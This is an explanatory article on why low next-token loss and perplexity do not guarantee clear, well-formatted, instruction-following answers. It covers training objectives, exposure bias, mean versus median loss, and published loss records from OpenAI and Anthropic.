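# Why low next-token loss does not guarantee answers that people find good

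## Next-token loss and the qualities readers judge

A language model takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to everything that could come next. Developers train it on an enormous amount of existing writing, adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, until the probabilities fit that writing as closely as possible. They measure the fit with cross-entropy loss. People who use the finished model judge its answers by how clear, concise and relevant they are, and never see the loss.

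Low loss and good answers often arrive together, but nothing in the mathematics guarantees it. The reasons begin with what the loss measures.

### Tokens, loss and perplexity

Language models read and write in tokens. A token is usually a word, part of a word, or a punctuation mark. GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, has a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens. At each position in a text, the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, and these probabilities add up to one.

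Training compares those probabilities with the token that actually came next. The loss at that position is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 1 costs nothing, a probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The cross-entropy loss L of a whole text is the average over its N tokens:

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

Here xᵢ is the token at position i, and the vertical bar means "given the preceding tokens". Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, exp(L), so people also call the loss log-perplexity.

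Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the sum with the sentence "I really like chocolate": give the model the first three words, look up the probability it gave to "chocolate", and do the same for every other token. With a full stop the sentence has five tokens. Suppose a model gave them these probabilities, which are invented for the example:

| Token | Probability given what came before | Minus natural log |
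|---|---|---|
| I | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| really | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| like | 0.30 | 1.20 |
| chocolate | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| . | 0.40 | 0.92 |

The last column adds up to 13.63. Dividing by five gives a loss of 2.73 and a perplexity of about 15.3. A model that spread its probability evenly over about 15 tokens at every position would score the same. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, and a model with no information would have a perplexity equal to its vocabulary size.

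"Chocolate" alone makes up a third of the total, although "I really like coffee" would also have been a fine sentence. The loss depends on how much probability the model put on the word the writer happened to choose. "Really" adds a lot to the loss for the same reason. Much of the loss on ordinary text comes from choices like these, where a reader would have accepted several other words just as gladly, so even an ideal model could not bring it to zero.

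Two loss figures are comparable only if both models were tested on the same text, split into tokens in the same way. Developers normally use held-out text, which they have kept out of training, so that memorised passages do not make the loss misleadingly low. Under these conditions, loss is precise and takes little compute to measure. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed it as a common measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's own figures. But because loss is an average, it can hide a few very bad predictions among thousands of good ones.

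### Predicting a text and writing one

During training, the model always predicts the next word from the true preceding text, which researchers call teacher forcing. Suppose the text reads "I really like chocolate", but the model gives "coffee" the highest probability after "I really like". The training program records the loss on "chocolate", and the model then predicts what follows "I really like chocolate", so the wrong guess never enters the text.

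When a model is in use, no author supplies the next word. The model produces probabilities for the next token, a separate procedure picks one, and the program adds it to the text before running the model again. Any earlier mistake becomes part of the text that the model continues. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) argues that researchers should distinguish faults in what a model learns under teacher forcing from errors it cannot take back while writing, because critics had often conflated the two. The loss is computed on text that other people wrote, so it does not directly measure the quality of what the model writes for users.

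The procedure for picking tokens is called decoding, and its best-known setting is temperature. At temperature zero, the program always picks the most probable token. Higher temperatures add randomness, so less probable tokens are sometimes picked. With the invented numbers above, "chocolate" would almost certainly never appear at temperature zero, because some other word would have a probability above one percent. Loss calculations use the model's original probabilities and involve no picking. A developer can therefore change every answer that users see by changing the decoding, without changing the loss.

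### From base model to product

A model trained only to predict the next token is a base model, and any training after that is post-training. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) described post-training in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, and later work builds on their account. They started from GPT-3, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter base model from 2020, and produced a set of models called InstructGPT.

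They hired about 40 contractors, who wrote good answers to sample prompts, and trained GPT-3 further on about 13,000 prompts with such answers. This step is called supervised fine-tuning. Its objective is still next-token loss, as *OLMo-Detect* (2026) notes in describing a current recipe, and only the training text is different.

Preference training came next. For each of about 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked four to nine answers that the models had written. The researchers used these rankings to train a reward model, a second network that takes a prompt and an answer and outputs a single number, which is higher for answers the contractors would be likely to prefer. The language model then wrote answers to another 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored each answer, and the researchers adjusted the language model to make high-scoring answers more probable. This was the first stage that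 trained the language model by evaluating complete answers it had written itself.

Developers have since added methods that don't need a reward model. Direct preference optimization trains the language model directly on pairs of chosen and rejected answers. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the reward model with a fixed checking program, which works when a rule can decide whether an answer is correct or meets a condition.

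In 2022 this further training took far less computing than the original training. Ouyang and colleagues report that it took 60 petaflop/s-days for their final 175-billion-parameter model, compared with 3,640 for training GPT-3 itself. (A petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) This fits Raschka's account, in which base training puts in the knowledge, post-training makes it accessible, and the harness, meaning the software around the model, lets the model apply it. The product people use combines all three with a choice of decoding method.

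### Five qualities of an answer

Besides truth, readers want many things from an answer. Five of them concern how the answer reads and whether it meets their needs.

An answer is clear if the person who asked can follow it without working out what the writer must have meant. Fluent answers can be unclear, even from the newest models. Willison (2026), writing in November, mentioned complaints that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra can be confusing in how it communicates, and passed on an example from a reviewer, Theo Browne, who had asked for a new level for the video game *Outer Wilds*. Two hours into the job, the model stopped and output a grammatical question that Browne had no way to answer, about which of two cryptically named video files an internal reviewing process wrote to.

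Absence of repetition means that the answer does not needlessly repeat a phrase, a sentence or an idea in new words. Format covers the answer's length, its division into paragraphs or lists, and the layout of code or tables, as the user specified or as the purpose requires. Instruction following means doing the task the user set, within the user's conditions. A neatly bulleted summary has good format but fails at instruction following if the user asked for a translation.

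A model is consistent if it gives the same answer in substance when someone repeats a question or rephrases it slightly. A reader cannot judge consistency from a single reply.

Formal ratings cover these qualities unevenly. Contractors working for Ouyang and colleagues gave each answer an overall mark from 1 to 7 and ticked boxes for specific issues, including whether it failed to follow the instruction and whether it kept to an explicit constraint, such as a limit of two paragraphs. Clarity and repetition had no boxes of their own, so they could affect only the overall mark or the ranking. No item compared a model's answers across repeated attempts.

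An answer can fail on these grounds and still be a reasonable prediction of text. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) gives the example prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with four more requests of the same kind, asking for explanations of gravity, relativity, the big bang and evolution for a six-year-old. This is useless as an answer but quite plausible as a continuation, because a line like that, standing alone on a web page, may well come from a list of exercises and be followed by another exercise. InstructGPT, given the same prompt, began by telling the child that people went to the moon.

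Ouyang and colleagues give two more examples of this pattern. GPT-3 responded to a request in French for a story about a time-travelling frog by writing three more story requests. It responded to a question about a piece of code by listing four multiple-choice options, as if the question came from a quiz. The researchers chose the prompts to illustrate this behavior but did not select the outputs, and they report that GPT-3 does answer the code question about half the time, so it often had the ability. OpenAI described its post-training as a way to unlock capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that users struggled to bring out through careful prompting. Ouyang and colleagues call predicting the next word "only a proxy" for what developers want from the model.

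### People at the model's own task

People wrote better than early language models but were worse at predicting the next token, which suggests that the two are different skills. *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, measured how well people predict text. Players on a website worked through a random passage from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, guessing each token before seeing the right one. The 60 participants were either staff and advisers of the laboratory or members of a Facebook group, paid 30 dollars an hour, and they made 18,530 guesses in total.

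People guessing the next token were right 29 percent of the time, while GPT-3 scored 56 percent on the same material. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which is less than a thousandth of GPT-3's size, did better than every player. Practice helped little. The seven people who made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, scored between 26 and 32 percent. Yet people write far more coherently than GPT-2, whose smallest version is about as large as GPT-Neo-125M.

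Training rewards a model for giving the actual next token a high probability, not just for guessing the likeliest one, so the researchers also tried to estimate human perplexity. Because nobody can state probabilities for 50,000 tokens, 54 people instead saw the opening of a text and two candidate tokens, one real and one generated by the smallest version of GPT-2. They chose one of eleven values between 1 and 99 percent for how likely the first candidate was to be the real one. The researchers estimated a perplexity from 1,640 such comparisons, and people again did worse than the small models. This result is much less reliable than the one for single guesses, because the calculation assumes that all people share the same probabilities, it rests on only 120 positions in text, and people who are bad at putting numbers on their confidence will score badly even if they predict text well.

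The guessing game has its own weakness, because people do not think in tokens. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only tokens that were whole words, 62 percent of the total, the gap between people and models shrank considerably. They could not tell how much it shrank because whole words are easier for people to guess, and how much because the filter also removed many rare names that models are good at predicting. Fabien Roger, one of the researchers, later commented under the original post, *Language models seem to be much better than humans at next-token prediction*, that its results had been "slightly overstated", but he remained confident that people do much worse than the smallest models used in practice to generate text.

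The researchers explain that a poor writer can be the better predictor because a writer needs to find only one reasonable way to go on, while a predictor has to weigh all of them, including differences of wording that no reader would care about. One visitor who tried the game reported guessing "deserved" where the text had "earned", and "drive" where it had "dedication". Both count as errors in the game, but hardly anyone would notice the swaps in an essay. Some of the models' lead also comes from knowledge. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* points out that models may store more general facts than people do, and that a superb next-token predictor could still be a bad planner.

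Other readers of the post objected to the comparison itself. One argued that people do not write a token at a time without memory of what they meant. They build up an understanding as they go, and they turn back to edit. This reader suggested that if your favourite authors took turns writing one token each, the result would probably be garbage. Another held that the brain may predict language very well internally and that a few hours with an unfamiliar game cannot reveal this. That may be so, and five hours of practice is a weak test of it. Neither objection changes the scores, but the one about editing largely explains why they don't show who writes better, since planning and revision are much of a writer's work and the game leaves no room for them.

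## How a low average loss can hide a bad answer

Next-token training trains a model to predict the training text as it stands, regardless of its quality. A model can do this well on average and still write badly, because the average can hide poor predictions and because developers measure the loss on text written by people rather than on the model's own writing.

### What a perfect learner would write

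Let p(x) be the frequency of a text x in the writing that the training collection samples, and let q(x) be the probability the model gives to the whole of x. A model's probability for a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the token losses of x add up to −ln q(x). The average of this sum over texts from p is the cross-entropy H(p, q), here per text instead of per token, and a line of algebra splits it in two:

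H(p, q) = −Σ p(x) ln q(x) = −Σ p(x) ln p(x) + Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)] = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the unpredictability that remains even for an ideal model, and training cannot change it. The other term is the forward Kullback-Leibler divergence from the data to the model, which is never negative and is zero only when q equals p. Lowering the loss is therefore the same as lowering this divergence, as Pimentel, Meister and Cotterell (2022) explain in *On the Usefulness of Embeddings, Clusters and Strings for Text Generator Evaluation*.

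A model with the lowest possible loss produces every text exactly as often as people do. If three in ten replies to some question on the web are rude or wrong, three in ten of the model's replies will be too. Supervised fine-tuning changes only p, the distribution of text that the model is trained to match.

Real models don't match the distribution of human text exactly, and the forward divergence penalizes some errors far more than others. It weights each error by p, so it counts errors only on texts that people actually write. The loss is infinite if a model gives zero probability to one of these texts, but giving probability to nonsense raises the loss only indirectly, by leaving less for real text.

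Suppose people give two answers to a question, A and B, equally often. One model gives each answer a probability of 25 percent and produces gibberish the other half of the time. Another gives A 99.9 percent and B 0.1 percent. The first model's average loss is 1.39 nats per answer (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural) and the second's is 3.45, while the lowest possible is 0.69. The model that writes gibberish half the time therefore has a much lower loss, even though the other model only writes answers that people give.

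Swapping p and q gives the backward divergence, KL(q‖p). It would reverse this ranking, because it is infinite for a model that writes things no person ever writes. Developers can't compute it directly because they would need to know p for texts the model has made up, and they only have a sample of real texts.

### Junk for 4.6 nats a text

*A note on the evaluation of generative models* (Theis, van den Oord and Bethge, 2015) gives an extreme example of how bad a model's output can get while its loss stays low. The paper discusses image generators, but its argument, which it credits to earlier work by van den Oord and Dambre, works for text as well.

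A model can produce junk 99 percent of the time and still have almost as low a loss per token as a good model. Consider a model that mixes a good model g with a junk model j. For each text it generates, it uses g with probability 0.01 and j with probability 0.99. The probability it assigns to any text x is 0.01 g(x) + 0.99 j(x), which is at least 0.01 g(x). Its total loss on x therefore exceeds that of g by at most ln 100, or about 4.61 nats. For a text of 500 tokens, that is at most about 0.009 nats per token.

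At the first token, the coin could have chosen either g or j, so the mixture gives the real token roughly a hundredth of the probability that g would give it. But j would hardly ever have produced that token, so the mixture's next predictions move sharply towards g's. After a few real tokens they are practically the same as g's, and the mixture has incurred nearly all of its 4.61 nats of extra loss. The loss is computed only on real text, so it doesn't count the junk that the mixture would generate.

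This also limits what the argument implies for a chatbot. As Theis and colleagues point out, the mixture may work very well once it has an input to respond to. Suppose j picks tokens at random from a vocabulary of 50,000, for a loss of 10.8 nats per token, and g predicts a user's prompt with a loss of 3 nats per token. After two tokens of the prompt, g has more than 99.99 percent of the weight, and the answer is fine. The mixture spoils the answers only if the coin flip comes after the prompt. The bound still holds in that case, at 4.61 nats per answer, but someone would have to build the model to give bad answers.

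The argument proves that a model can have low loss and still write terribly, but it doesn't show how often this happens in models that people train. If stored training texts replace the junk, the model writes flawlessly 99 percent of the time with the same small increase in loss. Theis and colleagues mention a 2013 experiment by Gerhard and others in which image models with better likelihoods did fool human observers more often. Those models all had the same training objective, which also matters for text.

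### One fatal token among hundreds

Averaging the loss over many tokens can hide a serious error in one of them. Suppose a 400-token answer about a medicine depends on the word "not". If the model gives that word a probability of 0.001, the loss on it is 6.9 nats, which adds only 0.017 nats to the average over the answer. But when generating the answer itself, the model would almost certainly write something else there, which might reverse the advice.

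This problem is worse for long documents, because few of their tokens test whether a model has used the whole document. *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early* (2026) identified the tokens in a set of government reports that a reference model predicts easily with the full text but much less well with only the latest 4,096 tokens. These made up 1.42 percent of all tokens in the reports. If a model's loss on each of them rose by 1 nat, its average loss would rise by only 0.014 nats.

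Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, proved that this can happen in the Transformer, the network design behind most current language models. The model's task is to copy a string of zeros and ones. In a Transformer with the usual ways of encoding position, changing one symbol of a long enough input barely changes the output probabilities. So if the model confidently copies a very long string, it will output the same string when one bit of the input is changed, and get that bit wrong. Its loss on the altered string is the average of one large but bounded term, for the wrong bit, and many tiny ones. If the model is certain of its original copy, this average approaches zero as the string grows, even though the copy still contains an error.

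One experiment compared a string of 0s with the same string ending in a 1, using a small Transformer trained for copying and Google's Gemma 3 4B. As the strings grew longer, the losses on the two strings got closer, while the chance of copying the final 1 correctly fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisier, partly because it sometimes tried to stop early.

According to Veličković and colleagues, the logarithm also causes trouble, along with averaging, because it penalizes confident mistakes heavily. For example, one model answering yes-or-no questions might be right 80 percent of the time and always give its choice a probability of 0.8, for a loss of 0.50. Another might be right 85 percent of the time but always give its choice a probability of 0.99, for a loss of 0.70. Choosing the model with the lower loss would mean choosing the less accurate one.

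Researchers tested whether a low loss can hide bad answers in training by teaching a Transformer to tell whether a string contains an odd number of ones. They saved a copy of the model every 100 steps. On strings no longer than those in training, loss and score had a correlation of −0.94, so copies with lower loss tended to give better answers. On strings of 128 bits, eight times the longest in training, the correlation was positive, and the copy with the best score had one of the worst losses. This is a toy task, chosen because it is known to be hard for Transformers, but users also ask for things unlike the training text.

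### Mean loss against median loss

A few tokens with very high loss can dominate the mean, so an alternative is the median, the loss that half of the tokens stay below. In *When Mean CE Fails* ("CE" is cross-entropy), Guo, Dennis and colleagues (2026) compared the two as guides to quality and found that which is the better guide depends on how the models differ from one another.

The researchers first tested fine-tuning. They generated 120 facts about fictional entities and expressed each as 30 question-and-answer pairs. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, on 20 pairs per fact and tested it on the remaining 1,200. The mean loss on the test answers was lowest after the fourth pass through the training pairs, at 0.216. By the twelfth pass it had risen 60 percent, to 0.346, while the share of wrong answers had risen only from about 12 to 15 percent. A developer who watched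 only the mean loss would therefore overestimate how much worse the model had become. Over the twelve passes, the share of wrong answers had a correlation of only 0.27 with the mean loss, but 0.84 with the median loss.

Most of the late rise in average loss came from a small number of test items. The 20 items with the highest loss were mainly fill-in-the-blank prompts, such as "Complete: Above Nimbusglade floats ____", where the model gave a question mark a higher probability than the right answer, Skyhold. It answered questions about the same facts correctly when they were phrased differently. The rise reflected a real fault for anyone using the fill-in form, but it was far out of proportion to the number of questions affected.

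The median loss was a worse guide than the mean for choosing which copy of the model to keep. The median kept falling after accuracy had peaked and was lowest after the twelfth pass, when the model got 85 percent of answers right. The mean was lowest after the fourth pass, when the model got 88 percent right, the highest accuracy in that comparison. The median's high correlation probably comes mostly from the early passes, when loss and wrong answers fell together.

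In their second experiment, Guo and colleagues changed the training objective to distillation, in which a "student" model learns to match the probabilities of a "teacher" model instead of the text itself. The teacher and students each had about 34 million parameters and learned from TinyStories, a collection of stories in simple language. Some students saw the teacher's full list of probabilities for each next token, and others saw only the probabilities of its 40, 15 or 5 most probable tokens. Each model continued 200 story openings, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored the continuations from 1 to 5 without being told which model had written them.

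| Model | Mean loss | Median loss | 95th percentile of loss | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 1.442 | 0.609 | 5.57 | 2.01 |
| Student, all tokens | 1.489 | 0.632 | 5.73 | 1.92 |
| Student, top 40 | 1.520 | 0.620 | 5.88 | 1.97 |
| Student, top 15 | 1.568 | 0.596 | 6.37 | 2.00 |
| Student, top 5 | 1.708 | 0.525 | 7.82 | 2.06 |

Ranking the students by mean loss gives the exact reverse of ranking them by judged quality. The student with the worst mean loss wrote the best stories. Its training text had left out the teacher's less probable tokens, so it gave them very little probability, and its loss was very high whenever a real story contained one. Tokens with a loss above 10, to which the model had given less than one chance in 20,000, made up 0.4 percent of the total for the teacher and 2.9 percent for this student. The lack of those tokens did no visible harm to the stories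 the student wrote. This result reflects the asymmetry of the forward divergence, which heavily penalizes a model for leaving out things that people sometimes write, whether or not a reader would miss them.

The differences in quality are small. The top-5 student beat the all-tokens student by 0.145 points, with a 95 percent interval of 0.06 to 0.24, but its lead over the teacher could be due to chance. A single judge model gave all the scores, which are near 2 out of 5. Guo and colleagues repeated the experiment with a different network design, and the top-5 student again had the worst mean loss and the best score, by a smaller margin.

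Their control group consisted of 18 saved copies of models trained in the ordinary way, in two sizes, at three learning rates (the size of each adjustment to the parameters) and for three lengths of time. In this group, mean loss ranked the models almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of −0.977 with the judge's scores, and the median did no better. Among the 15 copies from the distillation experiment, including the teacher's, the rank correlation was −0.186 for the mean and −0.911 for the median.

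So mean loss is a good guide when comparing models trained with the same recipe, but a poor one when the recipes differ, at least at this scale. Guo and colleagues recommend reporting the median and the 95th percentile alongside the mean, since all three can be computed from the same test run. The mean and median agreed on which of two copies was better in 96 percent of pairs in the control group, but in only 51 percent in the distillation group. Such disagreement is a sign that the mean may mislead, though it does not settle which figure to trust.

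### Continuing from its own mistakes

All of these loss figures come from teacher forcing, where the model predicts each token from the real text before it, whereas a model in use continues its own text. Researchers call this mismatch exposure bias, because training exposes the model only to real text. The concern is that an odd word makes the context unfamiliar, which makes another odd word more likely, until the answer becomes incoherent.

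The best-known version of the argument is a formula that *Beyond Exponential Decay* (Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues, 2025) traces to the AI researcher Yann LeCun. If each token goes wrong with probability e, an answer of n tokens is entirely right with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1 percent, that probability is 37 percent for 100 tokens and 2 percent for 400. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves the same formula for reasoning steps, under the stated assumptions that the steps fail independently and that the final answer is right only if every step is.

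Ordinary prose does not fit the second assumption. Most tokens have acceptable substitutes, and a writer can correct a mistake a sentence later. Arbuzov and colleagues propose separately counting the few tokens on which an answer depends. If 10 tokens out of 400 are critical, each goes wrong 2 percent of the time, and errors elsewhere do no harm, then about 82 percent of answers will have no harmful error. Their paper combines results from other studies, and they acknowledge that nobody has yet measured these quantities together on one benchmark.

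Errors at different steps are sometimes independent. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) found that mistakes over a certain kind of carry in long additions look independent for some models, especially Gemma 3 27B. More often, one mistake leads to others. If the error rate at each step stays the same, these cascades make a flawless answer more likely than the formula predicts, contrary to the claim in *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026) that they can make it less likely. The errors are concentrated in fewer answers, which makes those answers worse but leaves more answers with no errors.

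In *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022) tried to measure how errors accumulate when a model continues its own text. They used a result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. If a model's average error per token on real text is ε, its total error over T tokens of its own text lies between Tε, when nothing accumulates, and T²ε in the worst case. They had the smallest GPT-2 continue 20,000 Wikipedia passages to a length of up to 512 tokens, and used a fine-tuned GPT-2 as a substitute for the true distribution. Total error grew nearly in proportion to the square of the length. Loss on real text had a correlation of 0.9997 with the per-token error on real text, but only 0.40 with the per-token error on the model's own text.

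The amount of extra error depended heavily on the decoding method, even though the model, and therefore the loss, was the same. Always taking the most probable token led to 61 percent more error than the model would have made if errors had not accumulated. Sampling reduced the excess to 39 percent at temperature 1 and 25 percent at 1.2. The text generated without randomness was also full of repetition loops, which have separate causes. The fine-tuned GPT-2 used as a stand-in is a weak point, because it is unreliable at scoring text unlike anything on Wikipedia.

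He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) had come to nearly the opposite view in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*. They gave a Transformer trained on Wikipedia either a real passage or one of its own to continue. If errors accumulate, the continuations of real passages should be much better, and the gap should grow with the length of the passage. On automatic measures the gap was around 1 percent, and it did not grow. On a quality scale from 0 to 5, human raters gave 3.61 to continuations of 60 real tokens and 3.59 to continuations of 60 model-written tokens.

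Even when the model was given a real passage with its words shuffled, it went back to writing fairly good sentences, and the harm from the shuffling faded as it wrote more. Tianxing He and colleagues suggest that this self-recovery keeps errors from building up.

The two studies conflict less than they seem to. He and colleagues sampled at random and used passages of at most about 100 tokens, while Arora and colleagues generated up to 512 tokens and saw the most damage when they generated text without randomness. Length may well matter, since *Beyond Next-Token Alignment* (2026) found that, for a distilled model that handles both images and text, the gap between the model's error on true text and its error on its own text widened as answers got longer.

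The best evidence for newer models and longer tasks comes from Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*. They gave models a list of words, each with a number. At every turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs.

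To find out why, Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier turns. They counted a turn as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. With a faultless record, very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 were still almost perfect at turn 100. The models made more new mistakes as the researchers put more wrong totals in the record, and using larger models did not fix this. This is possibly because the models were predicting well, since another wrong sum is the most likely continuation of a record full of wrong sums.

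In contrast, the Qwen3 models in "thinking" mode, which were trained by reinforcement learning to reason before they answer, kept the same accuracy at turn 100 even when every earlier total was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. Reinforcement learning rewards getting the task right and may weaken the tendency to continue a pattern. The thinking models also worked out each turn without referring to their earlier answers.

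Models recover less reliably outside such a tidy task. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) cites work by Laban and others showing that models do not recover after taking a wrong turn in a conversation. *Pigeonholing* (2026) tested models on spatial puzzles with and without earlier mistakes in the conversation. GPT-4.1's success on a puzzle without the mistakes was only weakly correlated with its success with them (0.13), whereas the correlation for Gemini 2.5 Pro was 0.73. Sinha and colleagues found that asking models that don't reason first to check their own answers did not fully solve the problem, but deleting the earlier turns reduced it.

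## How well loss predicts the quality of the finished model

Post-training a large model is expensive, so developers want to know early which base model will make the best product, and they usually judge by loss. Guo and colleagues' comparison of small models suggests that loss is a useful guide among models trained with the same recipe but can fail when the recipes differ. Those small models had no post-training, though, while the models used in chatbots have had a great deal.

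### A chatbot whose ratings followed its perplexity

The most direct evidence that loss predicts quality comes from *Towards a Human-like Open-Domain Chatbot* (2020), in which Adiwardana, Luong and colleagues at Google described a chatbot called Meena. They trained the 2.6-billion-parameter model on social media conversations to predict the next token, with no preference training afterwards.

Human raters judged whether each reply made sense and whether it was specific to the conversation. For example, "That's nice" makes sense as a reply to "I love tennis", but it isn't specific because it would fit almost any remark. If raters hadn't judged specificity, a bot could have scored well by giving bland replies. The final score was the average of the percentage of replies rated sensible and the percentage rated specific.

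Differences in perplexity accounted for 93 percent of the variation in this score across versions of Meena. The version with the lowest perplexity scored 72 percent, while people scored 86 percent. The researchers suggested that lowering perplexity further might be enough to close the gap.

Tuning Meena's decoding and filtering its replies raised its score from 72 to 79 percent, half the distance to the human score, without changing the network's perplexity. The versions of Meena were also similar to one another, since they all learned to continue the same kind of conversation. This resembles the control group of Guo and colleagues, where mean loss was also a very good predictor. The evaluation of Meena didn't include requests for a table or for a summary in under 200 words.

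### OpenAI's loss record

For current models, the evidence that loss predicts quality comes mainly from figures that Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published in November 2026. They cover 13 base models, beginning with GPT-3.5. According to *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation group METR, OpenAI tested all of them on the same held-out text from its own codebase.

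The table gives five of the losses. The first two are approximate and come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The other three come from *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心. The last column converts each loss L into exp(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next.

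| Base model | Loss | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.761 | 47% |
| Unreleased model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 48% |

These steps look small next to the changes in what the models can do. 杨 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* that Pachocki links GPT-3.5's loss with fluent conversation and GPT-4's with effective step-by-step reasoning. New abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics appeared below 0.8, and at about 0.76 a model began to solve mathematical problems that had been open for years.

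Pachocki explains the link by treating a predictor as a compressor. A token that a model gives probability p can be stored in about −log₂ p bits, so a loss of 0.99 nats per token corresponds to 1.43 bits, and a loss of 0.732 nats to 1.06 bits. To use fewer bits, a model has to use every regularity it can find in the text, from shallow ones like spelling to much deeper ones. For example, if a file contains a program followed by its output, the only reliable way to predict the output is to work out what the program does.

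On this view, prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly "harness" an intelligence that next-token training has already created. OpenAI had said much the same of InstructGPT. Pachocki's example is GPT-4, whose base model could already reason in steps. OpenAI later built its "o" series of reasoning models on this ability.

A small fall in loss can greatly improve a model's success on a long task, which makes the argument more plausible. Suppose a task succeeds only if 50 critical tokens are all right. A model that gets each token right 95 percent of the time completes the task 8 percent of the time. At 98 percent per token it succeeds 36 percent of the time, and at 99 percent, 61 percent of the time. If the model's probabilities match its per-token accuracy, going from 95 to 99 percent lowers the loss on those tokens only from 0.05 to 0.01. Pachocki also points out that nobody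 knows the entropy of the test text, which is the lowest possible loss, and that small improvements near that limit may bring large gains in ability.

The same arithmetic makes it hard to forecast a model's capabilities from its loss. A developer can know the next model's loss without knowing which tasks' critical tokens the model will start to get right. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, as saying that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki expects new capabilities between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be.

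For a long stretch, loss hardly moved while the products improved enormously. Mowshowitz observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, differ little in loss, so OpenAI's progress between 2023 and late 2025 came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models. According to Cotra and Denain, loss fell by about 0.022 nats a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 nats a year after that. Progress on a widely used index of capabilities did not speed up to the same degree, as 机器之心 notes in reporting METR's analysis, so a given drop in loss evidently doesn't produce a fixed gain in capability.

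The philosopher Toby Ord has raised the possibility that some of the acceleration comes from how OpenAI measured the loss. OpenAI says it had only a small amount of held-out data. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the shape of the curve, but he also mentions that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) between GPT-4 and GPT-4o.

Different tokenizers make comparisons between companies even harder. Suppose two models predict a document equally well, each with a total loss of 1,000 nats. If one splits the document into 1,250 tokens and the other into 1,600, their losses per token are 0.80 and 0.63. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, Davidmanheim (2026) objects that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI and so gets lower losses per token for the same predictive skill. Dividing the total loss by the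 number of characters or bytes removes this problem if both companies test on the same text.

Raschka finds it "fascinating" how well log-perplexity still correlates with the performance people perceive. That description fits the whole curve from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra, but the correlation is hard to see over the three years from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2.

### Equal loss, unequal scores

Two weeks after Pachocki's post, Anthropic's chief science officer replied with his own company's loss record. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss "an excellent research tool" that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But loss is measured on the base model, so it cannot reflect anything that reinforcement learning adds later.

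Kaplan compares loss with scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number per model. The index uses item response theory, a method from educational testing, as the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* explain. In its common form, the method assumes that a model with ability θ scores

1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − d)))

on a benchmark with difficulty d, where a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. A computer fits all the abilities and difficulties together. Models that have taken different tests can then share a scale, as long as enough of the tests overlap. The scale has no natural zero, so a score of 150 does not mean 20 percent more ability than 125.

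Kaplan's scores come from Anthropic's internal version, which adds hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. They are not directly comparable with Epoch's public scores, according to a companion set of notes titled *Epoch AI*. These are the figures that 机器之心 reports:

| Model | Loss of its base model | Index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |
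| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |

The Claude losses are much lower because Anthropic uses its own test text and units, so Claude's losses can only be compared with one another. Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, reports Kaplan's warning that only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable.

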